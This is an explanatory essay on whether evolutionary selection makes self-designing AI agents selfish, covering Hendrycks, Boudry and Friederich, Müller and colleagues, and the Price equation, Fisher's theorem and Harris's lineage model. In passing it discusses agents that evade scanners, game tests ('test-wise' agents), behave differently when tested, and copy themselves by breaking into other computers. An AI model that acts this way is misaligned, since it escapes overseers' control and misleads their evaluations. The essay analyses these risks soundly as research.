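The argument relies heavily on a broad definition of selfishness, under which an agent that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often counts as selfish. This definition nearly guarantees the second premise, because selection favours whatever spreads. But Hendrycks concludes that the agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a much narrower claim. An agent can also spread because it cooperates well and people like it.

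### Breeding is selection too

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, find a similar shift in meaning in the phrase "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. Many breeders chose dogs for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive ones or kept them from mating. The dogs varied in temperament, passed it on and left different numbers of puppies, which meets Lewontin's conditions, yet the result was the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks's evidence that selection favours selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without a breeder. Boudry and Friederich therefore accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but deny that selfishness follows.

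Hendrycks had noted the distinction in an appendix but set it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, but they think the distinction is crucial to predicting which traits will evolve.

They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and retire. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control of their reproduction.

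Competition between companies might still produce a trait that no company wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines competed hard and flying became safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punished crashes. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. But they see no reason why selfish systems in particular should have the advantage, as long as the criteria people enforce are unrelated to selfishness or count against it.

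The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues suggests that reassurance is a little too quick. Their payment rule charged agents for token use and ignored accuracy, but accuracy collapsed anyway because the two were linked, with a correlation of 0.82 across all agents. A criterion that ignores selfishness could likewise raise or lower it. Still, the experiment bred careless arithmetic, and nothing in the result suggests that agents come to seek power. It supports a general worry about traits left out of the selection criterion better than it supports Hendrycks's specific prediction.

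### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make much the same distinction under different names. In a breeder scenario, people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites. Because these programs were very simple, the three researchers think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it is as intelligent as people. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

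They also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers selected for wool, milk or the size of a corn cob, none of which helps an animal or a plant escape. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which means "closing the very gap that enables human control", according to a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his reply to the paper.

According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to escape it, unless the control is perfect. Antibiotics do this to bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies of an agent on the internet, and 1,000 of them have a heritable quirk that hides them from a scanner. Each sweep of the scanner deletes 99% of the others. After one sweep, 9,990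 ordinary copies remain, and the hidden ones have gone from 0.1% of the population to 9%. After a second sweep, about 100 ordinary copies remain, and the hidden ones make up 91%. If the scanner had caught only half of the ordinary copies each time, the hidden ones would make up 0.4% after two sweeps. The stricter scanner is still far more effective, because it leaves about 1,100 copies instead of 250,000, but it can't detect 1,000 of those that remain.

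Boudry replies that a capable AI system doesn't necessarily want to escape. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can have a capacity without the inclination to use it, but a chess program can only choose moves. Developers select coding agents for skill at running commands, finding flaws in software and working for hours without help, and an agent would need the same skills to copy itself onto someone else's server. Müller and his co-authors have a strong case about the ability, but they have shown less about where the inclination would come from.

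In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of AI will have to judge complex systems by what they do, because nobody can tell what they might do by inspecting their internals, and that such tests can miss rare disasters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the agent then performs a million tasks a day, the disaster will happen about ten times a day.

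Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, breeding dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, though it sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. But a poisonous potato is still poisonous when the breeder tests it, whereas an AI agent may be able to tell a test from a real job and behave differently. Boudry and Friederich had considered this objection and called it close to circular, because an agent that hides its selfish motives must already have them. Their reply works against the claim that scheming explains where selfishness came from. It doesn't address an agent that, without any motive, does better on the checks than on the job.

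### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian. A population might meet Lewontin's conditions but copy its traits badly, for instance, or owe most of its reproductive success to luck. AI development differs from standard biological cases in several ways, which count against different parts of Hendrycks's argument.

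Mutations in nature are random in the sense that they don't arise because they would be useful, but an engineer or a language model changes a program for a reason. Suppose one random edit in a thousand helps, but one in five of a model's edits does. Picking out the good edit takes about ten yes-or-no decisions from a thousand edits and a little over two from five, so the model's choice of edits replaces nearly eight of the ten decisions that selection would otherwise have to make. This weakens the claim that selection will be a dominant force. Pilgrim and colleagues saw a possible example in a control group where accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even though they removed agents at random. This may have happened because the model that reworded the prompts tended to make them more elaborate, although with only ten runs the rise could be chance. Directed variation also makes change faster, so it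 isn't a reason to worry less about speed.

AI systems can also pass on what they learn. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the arm strength their parent gained from work, but if a coding agent writes itself a note about a bug, every copy made afterwards can have the note. A whole line of agents can then improve without any of them failing or disappearing, so selection again explains less of the improvement. If anything, this makes heredity stronger. But it weakens the breeder's control, because an agent can pass on habits it picked up after the last inspection.

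AI lineages also copy from one another. Companies borrow each other's methods, and developers merge the weights of separately trained models. Stuff reports that *Evolvable AI* suggests a language model could predict which function it needs, find the code for it and add it to itself. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. If every rival copies the new file viewer within a month, all of them pass 130 tasks, and the lineage that invented it gains no extra descendants. This weakens heredity, and therefore the claim that selection will dominate. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because bacteria swap genes all the time and antibiotic resistance still spreads among them. In the firm's case, the file viewer has spread even though no single lineage of agents has.

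Large jumps matter mainly for the claim about selfishness. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and imagines millions of AI generations within one human lifetime. Natural selection builds complicated traits through many small steps, each of which has to be beneficial. A developer who replaces the architecture and retrains from scratch may erase the traits that had accumulated. Hendrycks can reply that the new model still inherits data and training methods. But while a faint resemblance satisfies the heredity condition, it may not be enough for a drive for dominance to accumulate over many generations. The objection is much weaker for agents that make small edits to their own harness, because each version is nearly the same as the last.

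It is also often unclear what is being selected. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems trying to survive. If the thing that spreads is a training recipe, selection favours recipes that developers want to use again. We can infer little from that about whether a model made with the recipe will try to stay switched on. Of all these differences, this one most weakens the claim that selection favours selfish agents, because a selfish trait has to benefit some particular thing that persists and gets copied.

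The answer can change from one system to the next. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking of each one, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check five properties:

- whether it can create new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, code or adapters (small add-on sets of weights) persist from one instance to the next
- whether something rewrites or recombines them
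- whether rewards, benchmarks or market success favour some versions
- whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud servers

A chatbot that a company updates twice a year fails most of these conditions, while an agent that keeps its own notes, rewrites its own tools and can rent a server comes much closer to meeting them.

### Who controls reproduction

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and the *Evolvable AI* group all agree that AI systems which copied themselves, varied and competed without human supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry supports banning the release of such agents. They disagree about how close that situation is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They grant that this isn't yet evolution. If the copies are exact, there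 is nothing to select, as Hintze points out, but an escaped agent that also rewrote its own prompts or tools would introduce variation. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

The domestication argument is strongest when people choose designs directly or through a fixed test. Boudry puts the Darwin Gödel Machine in this group, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Their warning about breeding for intelligence also applies when people choose in either of these ways, because it concerns breeders who are still in control but may lose it.

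Hendrycks mainly discusses competition in which nobody sets the overall criterion, and predicts that competition will push everything else in that direction. Scholars disagree about whether an open market counts as competition of this kind. Müller and his co-authors argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting, the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry calls it breeding with many breeders, which is how most dog breeds and crops came about, and adds that varied tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

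Biology doesn't settle the question, because biologists disagree about what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, write that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. For AI, the important question is probably whether the many selectors can see the harm and have a reason to care about it. A buyer who wants a cheap agent, for example, may never notice that it evades somebody else's filter.

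Neither comparison fits well when machines set the criterion. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system able to plan would direct its own evolution by explicit criteria, selecting no more blindly than a human breeder does. That removes the usual evolutionary reason to expect selfishness, but it gives no reason to expect criteria that suit people. The system would choose successors by its own goals, like the parent agent that approved of the test-wise version because it preferred small edits.

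## What does evolutionary theory prove about rising fitness?

A population that meets Lewontin's conditions will evolve, but it won't necessarily become fitter. Selection guarantees less about rising fitness than "survival of the fittest" suggests. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows this most clearly.

### The Price equation

In the earlier example, the test-wise agent changes 40 lines of code per task and leaves eight descendants, while the file-viewer agent changes 90 lines and leaves two. The average is 65 lines. If every descendant is an exact copy, the next generation's average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50, so selection has cut 15 lines. If each descendant instead changes five more lines than its parent did, because the model that writes the new versions tends to add comments, this imperfect copying raises the average to 55.

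The Price equation does the same bookkeeping for any trait. For each type *i* in the population:

- qᵢ is the type's share of the population, and wᵢ is the fitness of each of its members. The average fitness is w̄.
- qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄ is the share of the next generation that descends from type *i*.
- zᵢ is the value of the trait in type *i*, and zᵢ′ is its average value among that type's descendants.

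The change in the average trait is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. If we subtract Σqᵢ′zᵢ and add it back, the change splits in two:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The sum on the left, the selection term, is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, w/w̄. It is positive when types with more of the trait leave more descendants. The sum on the right, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

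Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the share qᵢ′ is defined by ancestry rather than resemblance. A descendant of the test-wise agent counts towards that agent's share even if the two have no code in common, and any difference between them goes into the transmission term. Hendrycks could therefore use the equation without assuming literal copying. Price meant the equation to cover selection in general, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to learning algorithms.

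The equation is true of everything, so it may seem to explain nothing. The biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield called it the equivalent of a tautology, and a group of critics compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you win by scoring one more goal than your opponent. Frank had called it a mathematical tautology himself, but he didn't mean this as a complaint. Mathematicians often rewrite a quantity in a form that makes something easier to see. He also grants that the equation alone can't follow a population through several rounds, because that requires knowing or assuming the fitnesses and the transmission in each round. The equation can show where a rise came from after it has happened, but it doesn't guarantee that one will happen.

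### Fisher's fundamental theorem

To get a promise, we can choose fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how much fitness differs across the population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes the result in a form equivalent to this:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + transmission term

If offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the transmission term is zero. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness can't fall. This is a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

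Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half has a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem gives a rise of 1/2, to 2.5. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the fitter half produces three quarters of the next generation and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5.

If the offspring of the fitter half have an average fitness of only 2, the selection term is still +0.5, but the transmission term is 0.75 × (2 − 3) = −0.75. Average fitness falls from 2 to 1.75, even though the fitter half left three times as many offspring as the other half.

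Perfect copying also limits how far fitness can rise. If the first example continues, the average goes from 2 to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93, but it never passes 3. Selection uses up the variation it works on, and with perfect copying nothing replaces it. A population can exceed its best founding member only if some offspring differ from their parents, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### What Fisher left out

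Fisher compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics and said it held "the supreme position among the biological sciences". The theorem describes only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes, with the environment held constant. For forty years most geneticists took it to mean that the average fitness of a species always rises, and many concluded that it was right only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that they had misread the theorem and that it was correct.

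Fisher defined "environment" broadly, to include the make-up of the population itself as well as the weather and other species. Suppose some coding agents share a server, and greedy agents finish more work by taking more than their share. When a fraction *p* of the agents are greedy, a considerate agent has a fitness of 3 − 2p and a greedy one has 4 − 2p. At p = 0.5 the fitnesses are 2 and 3, with an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. Selection raises the greedy share to 60%, which would lift average fitness to 2.6 if nothing else changed. But the server is now more crowded, so the fitnesses drop to 1.8 and 2.8, and the average falls to 2.4. The selection term was +0.1 (0.25 / 2.5), as the theorem requires, and the change in the environment was −0.2. If this continues until every agent is greedy, average fitness ends at 2, whereas a population of considerate agents would have had 3.

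Price wrote that selection improves a species' fitness to live "under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Those conditions keep changing, so he thought average fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise.

Fisher knew this. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to an equation for the total change that Fisher gave a few pages after the theorem:

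dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is average fitness, measured as a rate of growth, and W is the genetic variance in fitness. D is the rate at which the environment gets worse, and M/C is the effect of crowding, with C a constant. No species can grow ever faster without overrunning the earth, so in the long run these losses must cancel the gain from selection. The firm with ten places for new agents has the same limit. Once it has ten agents, they leave one descendant each on average, however good they become.

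In sexual species, W is only the additive part of the variance, which comes from the summed average effects of individual genes. Sex breaks up combinations of genes, so an advantage that depends on a particular combination may not survive into the next generation. When a maker copies an agent whole, the copy keeps those combinations, so the simple version above can use all of the variance.

Biologists still argue over how much the theorem matters. The theorem disappointed Price, who wanted one about fitness measured by a fixed standard. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, replies that natural selection has no foresight, so a measure of its effect should leave out whatever changes afterwards. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, sees merit in both views but no prospect of agreement. He points out that gradient descent,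 the standard way to train a neural network, also works by partial changes. It adjusts each weight according to the effect that changing it would have if the others stayed the same.

Grafen makes a good case about how to isolate selection as a cause. But the theorem doesn't supply the fixed standard Price asked for, which a developer needs to tell whether this year's agents are better than last year's.

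### Mutation-selection balance

Most random mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so in biology the transmission term is usually negative. Selection raises average fitness while mutation lowers it, and the population can settle where the two effects cancel, which is called mutation-selection balance.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* illustrates it with two genotypes, and the example here is a slightly simpler version. Suppose the fitter type has a fitness of 3, but 10% of its offspring are mutants with a fitness of 1, and the mutants breed true. The population settles with the fitter type at 85% and an average fitness of 2.7. In every generation after that, selection adds about 0.19 to the average and mutation removes about 0.19, so fitness doesn't rise even though selection continues.

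If the mutation rate goes up to 70%, the fitter type leaves only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 unmutated offspring, while each mutant leaves one. The fitter type then disappears, although it still reproduces three times as fast. Biologists call the mutation rate above which this happens the error threshold. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) describes a model in which the best sequence is 20 letters long and multiplies five times as fast as any other. That sequence still dies out if copying accuracy falls below about 92% per letter. A longer sequence needs more accurate copying because it has more places for an error.

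### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a type's success therefore depends on its mutants' fitness as well as its own. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genotypes sit near each other. A small mutation can greatly reduce fitness on a tall, narrow peak, while most mutants on a low, broad peak do nearly as well as their parents. When the population on the broad peak outcompetes the one on the tall peak, biologists call it "survival of the flattest".

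Harris gives a formula for peaks shaped like a bell curve. Once a population on such a peak has settled, it grows in each generation by a factor of

λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f_max is the height of the peak and d is the number of dimensions, meaning the number of independent ways in which a genotype can vary. The ratio ν is σ²/s², where σ is the typical size of a mutation in each dimension and s is the width of the peak.

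Suppose there are two dimensions. One peak has a height of 2 and is only as wide as a typical mutation, so ν = 1. The other has a height of 1 and is ten times as wide, so ν = 0.01.

| | Tall, narrow peak | Low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 1 |
| Growth per generation | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Growth if mutations are a tenth of the size | 1.81 | 0.99 |
| Growth with one dimension instead of two | 1.24 | 0.95 |
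| Growth with ten dimensions | 0.016 | 0.61 |

The best genotype on the tall peak has a fitness of 2, but mutation scatters its descendants so widely that the average member of the population has only 0.76. The population on the broad peak gains about 18% on it in every generation. If the two start level, after 20 generations the broad peak has about 30 times as many members. (Both growth factors are below 1, but only the difference matters for their shares.)

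The tall peak wins if mutations are much smaller, or if they can go wrong in only one dimension. With ten dimensions, it is very unlikely to win. A design with many parts that all have to be just right is at a similar disadvantage when changes to it are random.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (*Nature*, 2001) reported an experiment on small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. Researchers bred 40 pairs of populations, with a mutation rate four times higher in one member of each pair. In 12 pairs, the program that evolved under the lower rate copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these pairs compete at increasing mutation rates, the slower program won in all 12 once the rate was high enough.

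Six years later, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues tested the idea on two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007). They grew both in the same conditions for about 100 generations, until fitness levelled off. One population contained the fittest individual viruses but also a long tail of very unfit ones. The other had few viruses at either extreme.

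In direct competition, the population with the fittest viruses won. The researchers then repeated the contest with increasing doses of 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations, and the other population won at doses above roughly 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagenic drug also shifted the contest in that population's favour.

When Sanjuán and colleagues sequenced samples of both populations after treatment, they found more mutations in the winner, about 9.6 per 10,000 letters against 7.1. So the winner was not better at keeping the drug out of its genome, but it suffered less from the mutations. In a separate test, the researchers bred 24 lines from each population in tiny numbers, so that harmful mutations built up by chance. The average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in the population with the fittest viruses as in the winner. The two populations differed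 at 54 places in the genome, so robustness may not have been the only thing that helped under the drug. But it explains all of these results, and the alternatives explain only some.

Selection still favours the fit in these cases. Tejero and colleagues define effective fitness as the replication rate multiplied by the share of offspring that escape harmful mutation, and selection favours whichever type has more of it. We would predict the wrong outcome if we counted offspring for only one generation.

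### Which assumptions successor design breaks

Harris describes biological mutations as small, random and approximately reversible. AI systems that design their successors need not make changes of that kind, and the environment that selects among them doesn't stay fixed. The Price equation still holds because it is a mathematical identity, but results that assume such mutations or a fixed environment may not hold.

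The width of a fitness peak matters because offspring land close to their parents. This closeness roughly holds for a coding agent that edits one tool at a time, but a model retrained from scratch may land far from the old peak.

Biologists can also expect the transmission term to be negative because mutations are blind. A proposer that understands the code may make the term positive. If the offspring of the fitter half in the earlier example averaged 3.4, average fitness would rise from 2 to 2.8, with 0.5 of the rise due to selection and 0.3 due to better design. Pilgrim and colleagues may have seen such an improvement in their control group. But as Liu and colleagues warned, skill at programming doesn't guarantee skill at improving agents. If the agents that win most of the places produce bad successors, the transmission term can be more negative than it would be with random mutation.

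The transmission term also includes the effect of changing the test. When the firm's engineer replaced the automatic checks, the test-wise agent's score dropped from 140 to 118, though the agent had not changed. When scores rise or fall, a developer has to work out how much of the difference comes from the agents and how much from the test, which is harder when the evaluators are also evolving.

The landscape picture works neatly because Harris's formula treats mutation as reversible, meaning that a mutation from one genotype to another is as likely as the mutation back. Under that assumption, the population settles down without oscillating. But an agent that has replaced its file viewer has little reason to write the old one again, and its successors will build on the new one. Harris therefore expects no steady state and models self-design as a tree of programs in which no lineage returns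 to an earlier design.

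## Does fitness rise when programs design their own descendants?

Fitness can fall forever when programs design their own descendants, even if selection favours the fittest in every generation. Harris shows this with the tree model, then adds a condition under which average fitness must rise to the best value the programs can reach. But under that condition, almost every program ends up as a copy that never designs anything new.

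### The tree, the designs and the computing power

The tree starts from a single program, the root, and branches into every program the root might design, then every program those might design, and so on without end. Harris treats the set of programs as infinite because it is so large: the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all would crash or do nothing, but Harris expects many working AI systems among the rest. Each program on the tree has one parent and appears in only one generation. If a program copies itself, the copy takes a new place on the tree.

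Each entry Qₙₘ of the design matrix Q is the probability that program m, if it produces a successor, produces program n. These probabilities follow mechanically from each program's code, and people have no control over them. In Harris's words, "we run a particular program, and it does what it does".

People do control the fitness function, f, which gives each program a number, zero or higher, that determines how much computing power its descendants get. People may base that number on how well the program does tasks other than designing successors, or on their own judgement of the program. A program that often crashes before it produces a successor has lower fitness, and one that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero.

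If m is the parent of n, then

yₙ(t + 1) = Qₙₘ · fₘ · yₘ(t)

where y is a program's abundance, the size its population would have if computing power were unlimited. A firm with a fixed budget cares about shares, which we get by dividing each abundance by the total. Doubling every program's fitness doubles the abundances but leaves the shares as they were.

Suppose the root has a fitness of 2 and designs program A with probability 3/4 and program B with probability 1/4. One unit of the root then gives 1.5 units of A and 0.5 of B. If A has a fitness of 1 and B has a fitness of 4, the average fitness is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. In the next generation, A has 1.5 units of descendants and B has 2, so B's lineage has grown from 25% of the population to 57%. The total has grown from 2 to 3.5, a factor of 1.75. In the model, the total always grows each generation by a factor equal to the average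 fitness.

Fitness may still fall, for example if every program designs exactly one successor, with half its own fitness. The fitnesses are then 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each program is the only one in the population while it lasts, so average fitness goes to zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero because the population has no variation at any one time, and the transmission term is always negative.

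Competition doesn't necessarily raise fitness. Suppose every program designs two successors with equal probability, one with 90% of its fitness and one with 50%. Selection favours the better one every time, but after twenty generations the best program has only 12% of the original program's fitness, because selection can only act on the designs the programs produce.

### Lineage exponents

To find out which lineages last, we have to look further ahead than one generation. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total abundance of its descendants s generations later. Harris defines the lineage exponent as

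gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

The exponent is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. In each generation, a lineage's size multiplies by the average fitness of its members, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those averages over time.

Suppose one lineage has a fitness of 1.2 in every generation, and another has a fitness of 2 in the first generation and 1 after that. Starting from one unit each, the steady lineage grows to 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and then 2.07 units, while the other reaches 2 and stays there. The steady lineage is larger from the fourth generation on, and after twenty generations it has 38 units, or 95% of the combined total. Its exponent is 1.2. The other lineage's exponent is only 1, because a single doubling adds less to the average growth per generation as more generations pass. Over 100 generations, that average is a factor of about 1.007.

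A firm that compared these lineages after one round would choose the wrong one. Engineers who build self-modifying agents estimate a practical measure related to the lineage exponent, called clade metaproductivity, from the results of an agent's descendants.

A lineage's exponent is lower when fitness varies from one generation to the next than when it varies by the same amount within each generation. If half of every generation has a fitness of 3 and half has a fitness of 1, the average is always 2, so the exponent is 2. If the whole lineage instead alternates between a fitness of 3 in one generation and 1 in the next, the exponent is √3, or about 1.73. Starting from one unit, the mixed lineage has 1,024 units after ten generations and the alternating one has 243.

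Harris proves that a lineage exponent can never rise from a program to its descendant, even though a child can easily be fitter than its parent. This is because a descendant's lineage is part of its ancestor's. Suppose a program puts only 1% of its descendants into a design whose lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. The parent's lineage contains that 1%, so after t further generations it has at least 0.01 × 1.5ᵗ units. The factor of 0.01 doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, so the parent's exponent is at least 1.5 too. No program on the tree can therefore have a higher exponent than the root, though some may match it.

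Harris illustrates this with a tree on which every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The root has a fitness of 1. The first step adds or subtracts 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. A program that has improved at every step can have descendants with fitness as close to 2 as we like, so its exponent is 2. After even one step down, a program's descendants can no longer get arbitrarily close to 2. For example, a program that went up to 1.5 and then down to 1.25 is exactly as fit as the average of its generation, but none of its descendants can get past 1.5, and its lineage's share eventually shrinks to nothing.

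### Takeover and extinction

The same method works for a trait, which in this model is any yes-or-no property of programs, such as running tests before submitting a patch. We add up the abundance of all the programs with the trait and find its long-run growth factor. If every program has either trait S or trait T, and S has the higher growth factor, the share of programs with S approaches 100%. A small gap is enough, though its effect may take a long time to show. If S grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation and T by 1.04, and they start level, S is only 2.6 times as common after 100 generations but about 14,000 times as common after 1,000.

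The extinction criterion compares a trait with the population as a whole. If a trait's exponent is lower than the root's, the trait dies out, however common it is now. A trait can also die out when its exponent equals the root's. In Harris's example, one chain has a constant fitness of 1 and the other has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second chain's abundance shrinks as 1/t, so its share goes to zero.

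Some chains have no exponent. If a chain's fitness switches between 1 and 2, with each stay vastly longer than the last, its geometric mean never settles. Harris defines an upper and a lower exponent as the highest and lowest levels that the growth factor keeps returning to. S's lower exponent has to exceed T's upper exponent to guarantee that S takes over. If we know only that S has the higher upper exponent, S will come arbitrarily close to taking over infinitely many times, but T may keep coming back.

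We can use these criteria to determine which lineages take over, but not whether average fitness rises. In the halving chain, the root's lineage has taken over from the start.

### Keeping what is already there

Harris's weaker extra condition, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself, where η is greater than zero and the same for all programs. A program could meet this condition by proposing itself as one of its successors. The halving chain violates the condition at every step.

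Let f* be the best reachable fitness, meaning the highest value that programs descended from the root attain or approach. Harris proves that if η-preservation holds, the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η × f*. To see why, take any program with fitness f and follow only those descendants that are no less fit than their parents. At least a fraction η of each generation's offspring qualify, and every parent has fitness at least f, so this group grows by a factor of at least ηf per generation. The whole population is at least as large as this group, and we can choose f as close to f* as we like.

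This floor can be very low. With η = 0.1 and a best reachable fitness of 3, the floor is 0.3. If the root had a fitness of 1, the population's fitness could permanently fall 70% below the root's without violating the guarantee. The condition rules out a collapse to zero, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Average fitness may also rise and fall forever. In a counterexample from Harris, a main line of programs always has a fitness of 1 and passes on a fraction η of its descendants to the next program in the line. The rest go into side branches, whose starting fitness alternates between zero and some value b from one generation to the next. When η and b are both 1/2, average fitness eventually alternates between 0.625 and 0.4, and the geometric mean of these values is 0.5, equal to the floor.

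### Locked copies

A program that proposes itself as a successor may still not preserve its design, because the copy also designs successors and most of those may be worse. Harris's stronger condition, η-locking, addresses this by requiring every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies of itself.

If η-locking holds and reachable fitness has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to f*. Harris also proves the stronger result that, for any margin, the share of programs with fitness within that margin of f* approaches 100%.

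The proof divides the population into two groups, using a fitness threshold just below f*. If η = 0.1 and f* = 3, for example, the threshold could be 2.9. One group contains the locked programs with fitness above 2.9, and the other contains all the remaining programs.

1. Since f* is the best reachable value, some program with a fitness above 2.9 eventually turns up. Say it has 2.95. Its locked copies then multiply by 2.95 in every generation.
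2. Most programs outside the locked group have a fitness of 2.9 or less, so they multiply by at most 2.9.
3. The remaining programs outside the group are fitter than 2.9 but not locked. At least a tenth of their descendants are locked copies with the same high fitness, which belong to the locked group. Outside it, these programs therefore leave at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.
4. Nothing ever leaves the locked group, because locked programs produce only copies of themselves.

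The locked group grows by a factor of at least 2.95 per generation and everything else by at most 2.9, so by the takeover criterion the locked group's share goes to 100%. Average fitness must therefore eventually reach at least 2.9. The same argument works for any threshold below 3, so average fitness approaches 3.

The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. If those locked copies started a million times rarer than everything else, the growth rates in the proof would guarantee them an equal share only after about 800 generations. Before those generations can begin, some program has to design the 2.95 version, which could take arbitrarily long.

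Locking lets average fitness recover in the halving chain. If a tenth of each program's descendants are locked copies, average fitness falls from 1 to 0.41 by the second generation, then climbs back to 0.96 by the fifth. By then, 93% of the population is locked copies of the root. No reachable program is fitter than the root, so the population has converged to the best value without improving on its starting point.

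Harris also gives an example in which designs improve forever. The nth program in a main line has fitness n/(n + 1), so the fitnesses are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A fraction η of each program's descendants are locked copies, and the rest are the next program in the line. No program has a fitness of 1, but f* is 1, and the theorem shows that average fitness converges to it. With η = 1/2, the numbers are as follows.

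| Generation | Fitness of the newest design | Average fitness | Share that can still redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | Practically zero |

Without locking, the whole population would move to the newest design each time, and average fitness in the tenth generation would be 0.92 instead of 0.77. Locked copies protect a population against bad designers, but they slow its gains in fitness when its designers are reliable.

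### What the guarantee costs

The last column of the table is one case of a general result. Whenever η-locking holds and reachable fitness is bounded, locked programs take over the whole population. The programs that still redesign themselves produce every improvement, but their share of the computing power goes to zero. A firm that wanted recursive self-improvement would therefore end up running nearly all of its computing power on programs that had stopped improving themselves.

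For a real firm, this is worse than the theorem suggests. Harris's equations treat the population as endlessly divisible, so a redesigning line with 0.003% of the population can still design the next version. By the twentieth generation, a firm running 1,000 agents very probably has none left that can redesign. Its average fitness then can't rise above that of the best design it has already locked in.

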